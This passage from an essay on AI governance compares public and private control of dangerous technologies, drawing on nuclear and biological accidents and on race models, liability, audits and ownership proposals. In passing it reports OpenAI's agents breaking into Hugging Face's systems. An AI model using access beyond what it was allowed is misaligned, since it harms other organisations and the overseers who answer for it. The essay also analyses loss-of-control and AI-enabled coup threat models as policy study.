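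Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's plutonium research in Chicago. Compton wrote in his memoir that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity (quoted in Polborn, 2025, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*). Further calculations reassured him, and the work continued. The scientists running the project judged a risk to everyone on Earth, and the public had no say because the project was secret.

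Accounts differ on how much risk they accepted. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959 and reported that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe rejected this story in 1976. He wrote that the calculations had shown ignition to be impossible, so nobody had weighed a probability against a threshold. A technical report that Teller and two colleagues completed in 1946, a year after the first bombs, supports Bethe on this point, since it gives no probability. It finds that the gas would lose more energy than it gained, even under assumptions that favour ignition. But its conclusion calls for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

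Polborn calls the three-in-a-million figure "pure fantasy" for a different reason. Any one model of the explosion predicts either that the atmosphere ignites or that it doesn't, so the uncertainty was about whether the physicists had the right model. He suggests that 1 percent might have been a more realistic estimate. That seems high if the margin was as wide as Bethe believed, because only a large error in the dangerous direction would have mattered, although physicists working on bombs did make large errors.

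### Castle Bravo, Hanford, Mayak and Sverdlovsk

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it released 15. They knew that the lithium-6 in the fuel would produce tritium, which feeds the fusion reaction, but they thought the lithium-7 would do almost nothing. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) explains that the lithium-7 also turned into tritium, much faster than they had expected. Nielsen is glad that physicists made their mistake about lithium and not about whether a bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere.

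Fallout landed on inhabited atolls and on a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone. One of the boat's 23 crew died that September. Nielsen estimates that more than a thousand people had serious radiation exposure, and notes that the death toll is disputed.

The designers made an honest mistake, but the commanders could have prevented some of the harm. Hours before the test, forecasters reported that the winds were turning towards inhabited islands, but the commanders went ahead. They took two days to evacuate Rongelap, the worst-hit inhabited atoll. Ten days after the test, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that the evacuated islanders were well, although many had already felt sick. Burns and hair loss followed. The islanders could not vote anyone out of office, because the United States governed the Marshall Islands on behalf of the United Nations and the islanders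 were not American citizens.

American citizens fared little better near the government's Hanford plutonium works in Washington State. From 1944 the site released radioactive iodine, which settled on pasture and reached children through cows' milk. In December 1949 the operators deliberately released several hundred times as much radioactive iodine as later escaped in the Three Mile Island accident, apparently to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium plants. Local people did not find out until 1986, when the Department of Energy published thousands of pages of documents. Cleaning up the site will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

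Mayak, the Soviet equivalent in the Ural Mountains, poured highly radioactive waste into a river that villagers drank from. In 1957 a waste tank there exploded after its cooling failed, and the authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of the area over the next two years. The Soviet government did not admit to the explosion until 1989. The CIA had heard about it decades earlier but kept its reports classified until the 1970s.

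In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. City doctors identified the disease only after an autopsy eight days later. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. A former official of the Soviet weapons programme later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started without a new one, but he had heard this second-hand.

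We cannot tell from these cases whether governments have more accidents than companies, because governments did nearly all the work on nuclear and biological weapons and there is no private record to compare. Companies have had terrible accidents too. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant majority-owned by the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. But the government cases do show that a government can harm its own citizens on a large scale without voters punishing it at an election.

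### Secrecy, urgency and self-regulation

Voters can punish a government only for harm they know about. Even in the United States, which held free elections, people near Hanford went without the information they needed for more than 35 years. Officials could justify some of the secrecy by the need to hide plutonium production from the Soviet Union, but it also protected them from residents who would have objected.

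Hanford also put speed ahead of safety, for reasons unrelated to profit. Radioactive iodine decays by half every eight days, so storing used fuel for another two months before processing would have eliminated more than 99 percent of the iodine. But in 1945 the Army wanted plutonium for bombs as soon as possible, so the site processed fuel after a much shorter wait.

No independent body could order the site to wait. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Army in 1947, made nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and set the safety rules for both. In 1974 Congress divided the commission's work between two agencies (Rothwell 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*). One developed nuclear power and later became part of the Department of Energy, while the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission became responsible for public safety. This change mainly affected commercial reactors, because the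 agency that ran the weapons plants, including Hanford, continued to oversee their safety. Even for commercial reactors, a separate regulator did not solve every problem, because a rapidly changing industry and a series of accidents overwhelmed its staff.

AI companies also keep secrets, hurry and write many of their own safety rules. But a government can imprison people who reveal what it is doing, and can keep its records closed for decades. Hugging Face was free to announce the break-in by OpenAI's agents, whereas a company that found a classified government model in its systems might not be allowed to say so.

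### Ordinary plants under public and private owners

For routine work, there are enough public and private operators to compare. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares how well public and private operators obeyed two American environmental laws. It uses records for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and for 4,277 large water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities.

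The comparison allowed for differences in size, recent inspections or penalties, local income and several other factors, as well as differences between states and years.

| Outcome | Public owners compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a clean-air rule | 9 percent more likely | Yes |
| Serious clean-air violation | 20 percent more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14 percent more | Yes |
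| Failures to test water or report results | 29 percent more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean-air violation | 1 percent less likely | No |
| Fine after a clean-air violation | 20 percent less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percent less likely | No |

The clean-air differences are small in absolute terms. About 11 percent of the power plants and hospitals broke a rule in a given year and about 5 percent committed a serious violation, so public ownership added roughly one percentage point to each rate. These results combine power plants with hospitals, and the difference was no longer significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large polluter.

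The gap for water utilities is larger than the table suggests. The regression results imply that a public utility had about 60 percent more health violations than a similar private one. The 14 percent figure is lower because it is the difference for a typical utility, which has few violations, divided by an average that the worst utilities push up.

A private utility can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but a public manager may need politicians to approve higher charges. Penalties also work less well on public bodies, because a fine takes money from the taxpayers the regulator is supposed to protect, and the regulator can hardly close a city's only water supply. Public bodies can ask politicians to change the rules, too. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, and Congress then exempted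 the dam from the law.

Konisky and Teodoro did not directly test these explanations. Public operators may also take on places that private ones avoid, with older pipes or poorer customers, and the study could only partly adjust for this. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports Konisky's warning that privatisation can bring its own problems, including a loss of accountability.

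#### Nuclear plants that began to compete

A second comparison comes from sales that strengthened the profit motive. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that had to compete on price. These companies lost more when a reactor stood idle than the utilities had, because regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs. Most of the utilities were private too, so the sales are evidence about competition, not public ownership.

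*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept, which removes industry-wide trends. Hausman looked at fires, sudden unplanned changes in power, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety did not get worse after the sales and seems to have improved, although such events are rare and the estimates are imprecise. Earlier research had found that the sales raised electricity generation by 10 percentage points. Hausman suggests that the new owners maintained their reactors better because every shutdown cost them a lot of revenue.

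The improvement in safety may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. A cautious conclusion is that competition did not visibly harm safety at these plants.

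Even that result depended on a strong regulator. Hausman points out that limited liability gives owners less reason to prevent a catastrophe, and the threat of a forced shutdown partly offsets this. She also warns that her data do not measure the risk of catastrophe directly, and that an owner about to close a plant may skip repairs.

These studies give only limited guidance about building something new. A water utility knows which contaminants to test for, and thousands of similar utilities have already made the same mistakes. The designers of Castle Bravo had no rule about lithium-7 to follow, because nobody knew they needed one. An operator that loses revenue when a fault interrupts its work also has a reason to fix it, but a new AI model could be dangerous while working well for its customers. A public developer without customers might find it easier to hold such a model back, unless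 another government was close behind.

### From rival companies to rival governments

If a government took over its country's AI developers, they would no longer compete with each other. But other governments might then treat the project as a weapons programme and start their own. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* argues that competition between major powers can raise the risk of war and accidents and help dangerous technologies spread, but it acknowledges great uncertainty about how large these effects are and, in some cases, whether they raise or lower the risk.

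*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States must build *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, before China does. The premise is that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman conclude that this advantage, if real, would make the race extremely dangerous.

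If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear weapons, the rival would have good reason to attack the project before it finished. The rival might bomb the data centres or disable them with a cyberattack, hoping to keep the war limited. It might instead steal the model, which would end the leader's advantage. Better protection against spies would make theft less likely but an attack more tempting.

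The leader could avoid an attack if its rivals did not understand what it was building, but then there would be little reason to race them. It could try to hide its progress, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off attacking because they thought they could win the race, but then it would be too close for anyone to spend much time on safety.

If AI could give one country a decisive advantage, the danger of losing control of the AI would also be greater. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so a country could gain such an advantage only if its AI improved very quickly. Its researchers would then have less time to learn how to control the AI, and an uncontrolled system that could defeat any army would threaten its makers as well as their enemies.

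This argument is strongest against people who want to race for total military superiority. If AI improves military power only gradually, a rival has less reason to risk a war over it. But governments could still fight over a decisive advantage they wrongly believed was close.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government could decide to build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build it and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't, and they consider these outcomes equally bad. They will build it. If they could reduce the 20 percent to 5 percent, perhaps through an agreement they could verify, they would wait.

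Each country therefore prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to, a situation called a *trust dilemma*. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. A country then does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. If mutual restraint is worth only 3, the required chance rises to 50 percent.

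#### When would both countries accelerate?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that the outcome depends on how large the prize is compared with the danger. In their model, two countries each choose between a careful approach and a faster, riskier one. The country that builds AGI first receives A and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If they choose the same approach, each has an even chance of being first. A careful country facing a fast one is first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either country chooses the fast approach, both lose c, which represents the danger.

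When its rival is careful, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating and loses c. It will therefore accelerate if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When its rival is already accelerating, the country incurs c whether or not it accelerates, so it always gains by accelerating too. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, it gains 20.

| | Danger costs each country 10 | Danger costs each country 30 |
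|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for the fast one, 30 for the careful one | 50 for the fast one, 10 for the careful one |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

If the harm from a race is set at 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If it is set at 30, a country that trusts its rival to be careful will be careful too. Katzke and Futerman's argument applies to the second case, because they think the dangers of a race are extreme. But a government that expected a large prize and a small danger would think it was in the first.

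Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which countries earn something from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. If both countries choose one approach and keep to it, mutual care is stable only if a careful country earns more per round than one that accelerates, by at least

[(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c](1 − p)/p.

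With a cost of 10 in the example above, this is about 1.1 when p is 90 percent and 10 when p is 50 percent. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that both countries have the same information and see the same danger, and that once one country accelerates, the second adds no further danger by doing the same. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing these assumptions could change the result. For example, if the second country's acceleration did add danger, that country would have some reason to stay careful even after its rival had sped up.

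### The most reckless rival sets the pace

In Polborn's model, developers, which could be companies or governments, can each make their technology stronger by removing restrictions. The technology causes a catastrophe if any developer goes past an unknown limit. If nobody does, they compete for a prize, and stronger technology improves a developer's chance of winning.

The danger depends only on the most reckless developer, so the others can loosen their restrictions to the same level without adding to it. All the developers therefore end up equally reckless. The one that wants the prize most determines how reckless they all become, however much the others fear a catastrophe.

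Let N be the number of developers and v the value of winning to the keenest one, if losing is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −1. Let α measure how much strength matters to the contest. At α = 3, a developer twice as strong as its only rival wins eight times out of nine. At α = 30, being 10 percent stronger is enough to win about 95 percent of the time. If danger rises steadily as developers remove restrictions, the probability of catastrophe is

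P = 1 / [1 + N²(1 + v/N) / ((N − 1)αv)].

The table uses v = 0.1, so the keenest developer fears a catastrophe ten times as much as it wants to win.

| Number of developers | Strength matters moderately (α = 3) | A small lead is nearly decisive (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

If one of two developers in the α = 3 column valued winning at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 6.7 to 23 percent. A cautious government facing a reckless one would do no better than if it were reckless itself. These figures are also for the safest stable outcome. An outcome in which every developer removes all restrictions is always stable, because one developer's restraint achieves nothing if the others have none.

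Two rivals are more dangerous than ten because a developer that loosens its restrictions slightly is more likely to overtake one rival than nine. If China and the United States each merged five companies into one national project, the number of developers would fall from ten to two, and the chance of catastrophe in the α = 30 column would double. A single international project would reduce that chance to zero because it would have no rivals.

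The claim that two is the worst number of developers depends on doubtful assumptions. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams usually make a race more dangerous if nobody knows who is ahead. Polborn also assumes that every developer faces the same limit, so ten equally careful developers create no more danger than one. Real companies build different systems, each of which might cause a disaster in its own way. The more reliable conclusion is that replacing many companies with two governments would not necessarily make anyone safer.

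### Who would control a national project?

Even if a government's AI were perfectly safe and had no rivals, the people controlling it might have too much power. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to defeat any foreign army would give its controllers the same advantage over their fellow citizens and make a successful coup far more likely. A race would make this worse, because officials would develop the system quickly and in secret, leaving Congress and the courts little time to limit its use.

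*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why AI might remove the usual checks on a dictator. Dictators need people to work, soldiers to obey and informers to report on everyone else, and any of these groups can refuse. A ruler with AI that could do all three jobs would have much less to fear from a refusal. The essay also notes that outsiders find classified programmes very hard to oversee, and that the public learned about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency only through leaks.

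A company with such a system would be dangerous too, and its leaders would not have to face voters. The essay quotes a message in which two founders of OpenAI told Elon Musk they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under the head of a rival company. But a company does not command an army or police force, and a government can shut it down. Under a national project, the same people could control the AI, the army and the agencies meant to investigate abuses. Public ownership could therefore reduce the risk of an accident by ending competition at home, but increase the risk of tyranny.

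### Can voters and treaties restrain a government?

Supporters of public control can reply that citizens have more ways to restrain a government than a company. In the United States, Congress can refuse to fund a programme, inspectors general can investigate it, and anyone can request its documents, although the government can withhold classified ones. Shareholders have similar powers over a company, but people who live near its factory usually do not.

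Governments can also make treaties with each other. After Castle Bravo, public alarm about fallout grew in many countries, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. The agreement took nine years, and France and China did not join, continuing such tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Still, the two largest nuclear powers kept the agreement during the Cold War.

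The Soviet Union broke another treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, almost immediately. The convention came into force in 1975 and banned the kind of work that caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. It did not provide for routine inspections, so other countries could not prove a violation they suspected. A laboratory that makes weapons can also look much like one that makes vaccines.

Katzke and Futerman expect AI to be easier to check. They argue that inspectors have succeeded when a weapon was easy to tell apart from civilian technology and separate from the ordinary economy, and that a superintelligence project would be both. The second claim is questionable if AI companies keep leading, because they train their most advanced models on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers. A separate military project might be easier to recognise, though governments would have strong reasons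 to hide it.

A treaty does not require public ownership, however. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants, and each government must make its own companies obey the rules.

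## Which arrangements could reduce the risk?

Governments have many options for reducing the risk from AI companies. The mildest make companies pay for the harm they cause but leave every decision about development to their managers, while the most drastic put the state in charge. Each option addresses only some of the causes of the danger. For example, making a company pay for accidents gives it a reason to take care but doesn't make winning the race any less valuable.

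### Liability and compulsory insurance

A company that has to pay for accidents will look for ways to prevent them, even if no regulator knows enough to tell it how. But a company that could not pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to be careful. Lawyers call such a company *judgment-proof*.

Suppose a company with $50 billion of assets faces a 1 percent chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage. A $1 billion precaution would halve that chance, saving society $5 billion on average. But the company can lose only its $50 billion, so the precaution would save it just $250 million on average. It would pay for the precaution only if courts could collect more than $200 billion from it.

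Compulsory insurance makes more money available to victims and gives the insurer a reason to prevent accidents. For example, American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and uses the results to set premiums. However, an insured company has less to lose from an accident, a problem known as *moral hazard*. Insurance makes an industry safer only if pressure from the insurer outweighs this effect.

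Trout compares two possible laws on AI insurance. A broad law would require many AI businesses to carry about $100 million of insurance against all kinds of harm. He expects it to achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest companies would buy the policies from their own subsidiaries. He prefers a narrow law that would require only a few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover from an outside insurer against specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

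Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell policies that large, since they have almost no past losses to base a price on. Trout therefore wants governments to encourage the developers to set up an insurer they own jointly, as nuclear operators did. If the developers couldn't agree, the government would make insurance companies provide the cover together. Either way, a single insurer would cover all the leading developers, so it would benefit from any safety research it paid for. Competing insurers have less reason to fund such research because their rivals benefit too.

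Insurers' incentive to improve safety also depends on the rules about who has to pay. Under a *negligence* rule, a company pays only if it was careless, and courts often judge this by what others in the industry do. An insurer that covers the whole industry might then prefer low standards, because higher ones would make its customers easier to sue. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the insurer saves money whenever it prevents an accident.

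The sums involved are small for the leading companies. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6 to 10 percent of a policy's limit each year for cover of a few hundred million dollars. At 10 percent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, less than Anthropic's daily sales at its October 2026 rate. In 2025, Trout thought a $20 billion liability could bankrupt several AI start-ups, perhaps including Anthropic and OpenAI, but that is now about three months' sales for Anthropic. Even in 2025, he doubted that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. An insurer's inspections and its power to refuse cover would therefore probably improve safety more than its prices would.

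Legal liability is a weaker deterrent against human extinction because nobody could collect damages afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* offers a partial solution. An AI system that doesn't behave as its developer intended might cause a costly accident or human extinction, and the developer can't tell in advance which. Fear of having to pay for an accident could therefore deter the developer from releasing the system. This works only if both dangers have the same cause, and if the developer doesn't expect to be beyond the reach of the courts once it wins the race.

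### Sharing the winner's profits

In 2020 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, under which AI companies promise to give away a large share of any extremely high profits from AI. The promise costs little today, because most companies will never make such profits. It affects safety by reducing the profits a company could keep.

Bova and colleagues added this clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a safe rival. Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Let d measure how much worse the teams find the donation than a prize they keep, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The teams then behave as if their enmity were

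e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Losing teams benefit from the donated money as much as the winner does, so the teams compete only for the money that isn't donated. The result is smaller than e whenever d is less than 1. A pledge therefore makes a dangerous race safer as long as the teams prefer the donations to a disaster.

Companies also have to gain from the pledge, or they won't sign it. Suppose everyone knows which team is ahead, and without a pledge that team would choose a safety level of s. Bova and colleagues find that some pledge benefits every team if

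d ≤ 1/(1 + s).

For example, a leader with a narrow lead might choose a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. If d is 0.2, a promise to give away 92 percent of the prize makes complete safety its best choice. Its expected payoff rises from 0.1 to 0.82, because a small share of a safe prize is worth more to it than a 10 percent chance of the whole prize. A leader that would have been fairly safe anyway gains much less, so companies have the most reason to sign when the race is most dangerous.

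Gan's model also suggests that a smaller prize would reduce the risk. When he reduces the prize from half to a quarter of what the industry would be worth at the end, companies cut the share of computing power they devote to capability from 50 to 8 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent.

It is hard to get companies to make the promise and keep it. In the version that Bova and colleagues study, any competitor can block the pledge by refusing to sign. The winner might also be powerful enough to ignore a court. OpenAI made a similar promise when it limited its investors' returns, but the limit ended when the company restructured in 2025, long before any windfall. Its non-profit foundation kept about a quarter of the company, so some provision for the public interest remained. A pledge of money also does little to restrain founders who want to win because they don't trust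 their rivals with the technology.

### Audits without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. Each will also have an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The agreement is voluntary, has no penalties and does not require the companies to publish what the auditors find.

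Audits could help outsiders tell a careful company from a careless one, a problem that liability leaves largely unsolved. But the accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from getting ahead.

In his model, if every company doubles the share of its computing power that it uses for safety from 5 to 10 percent, it also raises the share it uses for capability from 50 to 59 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 67.5 percent. If audits instead made safety research 25 percent more productive, the chance would fall to 63 percent if companies kept their old speed, but only to 66 percent if they sped up.

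In the cases where Gan makes safety research more productive, faster development cancels only between a quarter and a third of the gain, so audits do better than his conclusion about speed might suggest. He also treats an audit only as a way to increase or improve safety research, whereas a real auditor might find that a particular model was dangerous and persuade the board to hold it back. It is hard to predict whether boards would listen when the company faces no penalty for ignoring the advice.

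Audits could also reveal how close the companies are to one another in progress. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals who learn that they are close cut safety drastically. An auditor that works for several companies could avoid this by sharing what it learns about safety failures while keeping each company's progress confidential.

### A common rule on speed

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal. Sam Altman promised to match this commitment, ANI reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that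 the whole industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Anthropic had a good reason to accept evaluators on its own but ask for an agreement on speed. In Gan's model, if one of three companies cuts the share of its computing power that it uses for capability to 10 percent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 46 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if a rule holds all three companies to 10 percent. With a limit of 5 percent, the chance is 65 percent if one company adopts it alone and 40 percent if all three must. In both cases, one company acting alone achieves less than a third of the reduction that the rule would.

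In Gan's model with three companies, if one shows slight restraint, its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company would have without winning it. With four companies, the prize has to be worth more than eight times that amount. One company's restraint is therefore less likely to slow its rivals in an industry with many developers.

Companies may also ask for regulation out of self-interest, as Bueno de Mesquita explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026). A rule that applies to all of them lets each one spend more on safety without falling behind. This motive makes their support more believable, but it is also a reason to check whether the rules they propose would keep new competitors out.

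A voluntary agreement to slow down would be hard to maintain. If all companies slowed down equally, their relative positions would stay the same, so each could still gain by secretly speeding up. Inspectors would need to check how much computing power companies used to make models more capable, and that use is hard to distinguish from safety work and serving customers.

Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between companies to delay better products resembles a cartel. Gan notes that US guidance judges some joint research and standard-setting by its actual effects instead of banning it. He thinks regulators could treat limits on research differently from agreements on prices, but he doesn't claim such limits are harmless. Customers would get more computing power for existing models but wait longer for better ones.

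A law would make a private agreement unnecessary and could impose penalties, but it would need political support. Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). An American law would leave Chinese companies free to continue at full speed unless their government adopted similar limits.

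### Publishing what companies discover

Companies would have less reason to race if none of them could keep a lead. Gan considers an ideal case in which every company immediately publishes whatever it learns about making AI more capable. They would then all reach each level of capability at the same time, so research would no longer improve any company's chance of winning the race.

Publication also makes each company account fully for the danger it adds. A company that speeds up in secret gets the whole benefit of finishing sooner, while its two rivals share the extra risk. If the three companies pool their findings, the same effort adds just as much risk but brings the finish forward by only a third as much. Each company then faces the same trade-off between risk and benefit as the industry as a whole. In the model, the three companies slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone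 enforcing a speed limit, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent.

In practice, publication would fall short of this, because companies could delay their papers or withhold their most valuable findings. By Gan's figures, a company that published three months late would improve its odds against each rival by about 25 percent. Somebody would have to enforce prompt publication, which might be no easier than enforcing a speed limit.

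Open-weight models do not meet Gan's conditions either. Their developers may not explain how the models were trained, and usually release them only once they are finished. Competitors can therefore use and study the models without learning everything they need to keep up.

Publication would also help foreign rivals, and Gan leaves them out of his model. The catastrophe he considers is a loss of control over AI, so he does not count harm from criminals or terrorists who use the published methods. These dangers might outweigh the benefit of a slower race. A company that has to give away its discoveries also has less reason to pay for research.

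### A cautious public developer

A government could enter the race with its own project that puts safety ahead of speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can improve overall welfare "in some environments". The public project might reach AGI more safely than a company would, and UChicago Harris reports that it could also encourage private competitors to be more careful.

Adding a public developer could reduce the risk, depending on how companies respond. Suppose a group of companies would have a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A public developer then joins the race with a 25 percent chance of finishing first, and if it does, its AI would have a 10 percent chance of causing one. If the companies carry on as before, the total risk falls to 40 percent. But they might rush to beat the new competitor. If rushing raised the risk from a company finishing first above about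 63 percent, the total risk would be higher than before the public developer joined.

The public developer also needs a real chance of winning. UChicago Harris compares the idea to Switzerland's public AI project, but that project's model, Apertus, is too far behind to affect how the leading companies behave. A government that spent enough to catch up might face pressure to justify the expense by winning.

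Dziuda, one of the model's creators, suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. Mergers could reduce the number. The remaining companies would be fewer and richer, which should make them more careful in this model, but they would also have more power over customers and governments.

### Letting the whole world invest

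In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping AI development in companies but spreading their ownership around the world. People, pension funds and governments could buy shares, including buyers from rival countries. In one version, only citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI could buy the shares with the most votes. The host government would still regulate the companies and could stop development until safety standards were met, but it would promise not to seize the companies or impose punitive taxes on them.

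Shared ownership is mainly meant to reduce rivalry between countries. A government that owns part of the leading company has less to lose if that company wins. The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues gives an idea of how large the stake would need to be. In their example, the winner receives 100, the loser receives 20, and accelerating reduces a country's payoff by 10. Under these conditions, both countries accelerate. If the winner had to give the loser more than 20 of its 100, a country would no longer gain by accelerating against a careful rival. Bostrom mentions 20 percent as a possible limit on any one country's shareholding, and a stake of that size would be just about enough in this example.

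Shares would do less to calm a country that feared military defeat, because dividends would not protect it from an attack. Bostrom accepts that rivals would probably still run their own projects, and that foreign investment might only make those projects less urgent. Investors would also need to believe that the host government would keep its promise. To make that promise more credible, he suggests placing some data centres abroad. He even suggests letting several foreign governments, acting together, switch off American data centres if the United States broke the agreement, though Congress seems very unlikely to accept that.

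He compares his proposal with three kinds of public project:

- A Manhattan Project for AI would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live outside the United States. It would also need a great deal of public money, and could give dangerous power to whoever controlled it.
- A project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would share control among its member states. But governments might take years to set it up, and it would struggle to protect its secrets with staff from many countries.
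- Intelsat, an organisation that countries created to run communications satellites, gave its members votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. This is closest to Bostrom's model, but only states could be members. It also didn't stop the Soviet Union and its allies from building a competing system.

Bostrom's model has a clear practical advantage because companies can sell shares without a treaty. Anthropic went public in November 2026, which brought the industry a little closer to that model.

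His argument that it would be fairer is weaker. He estimates how unequally each model would distribute ownership on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). An American public project scores about 0.96 and worldwide shareholding about 0.90 to 0.92, so both are extremely unequal. The people with the fewest shares may be those who most need protection from an accident.

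Wide ownership has a mixed effect on the speed of development. An investor with equal stakes in every leading developer gains nothing when one takes customers from another, so these investors might support a slower pace. But managers would still want their own company to win, and millions of new shareholders would have a financial reason to oppose strict regulation.

### Control without ownership

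The US government already has a lot of power over companies it doesn't own. Bostrom points to defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin. The government is their main customer and places inspectors in their factories. It decides who may work on secret projects and what the companies may sell abroad. Under the Defense Production Act, it can order companies to serve it before other customers, and it can block foreign investors from buying control of sensitive businesses.

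AI developers depend less on the government because most of their customers are private. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, though the litigation continued.

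The export-control order that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 in June shows that officials can stop a private model quickly without buying the company or waiting for a new law. The Pentagon dispute shows that they can also use their power to make a company loosen its restrictions. Whether this power makes AI safer therefore depends on what officials want and on whether courts can restrain them.

A government can also buy part of a company. In August 2025 the United States took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. It did not take a seat on the board. A similar stake in an AI developer would give taxpayers a share of the profits, but it would do little to slow development. It would also give the government a financial reason to regulate the company less strictly.

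### Nationalisation

The best argument for public ownership is that it would end competition between a country's own developers. With only one developer, Gan's formula gives the same pace as a common rule, because that developer has no rival to beat and no one else shares the danger. The state also would not have to bargain with several companies over every new precaution, and Aschenbrenner expects it to guard the technology better against spies.

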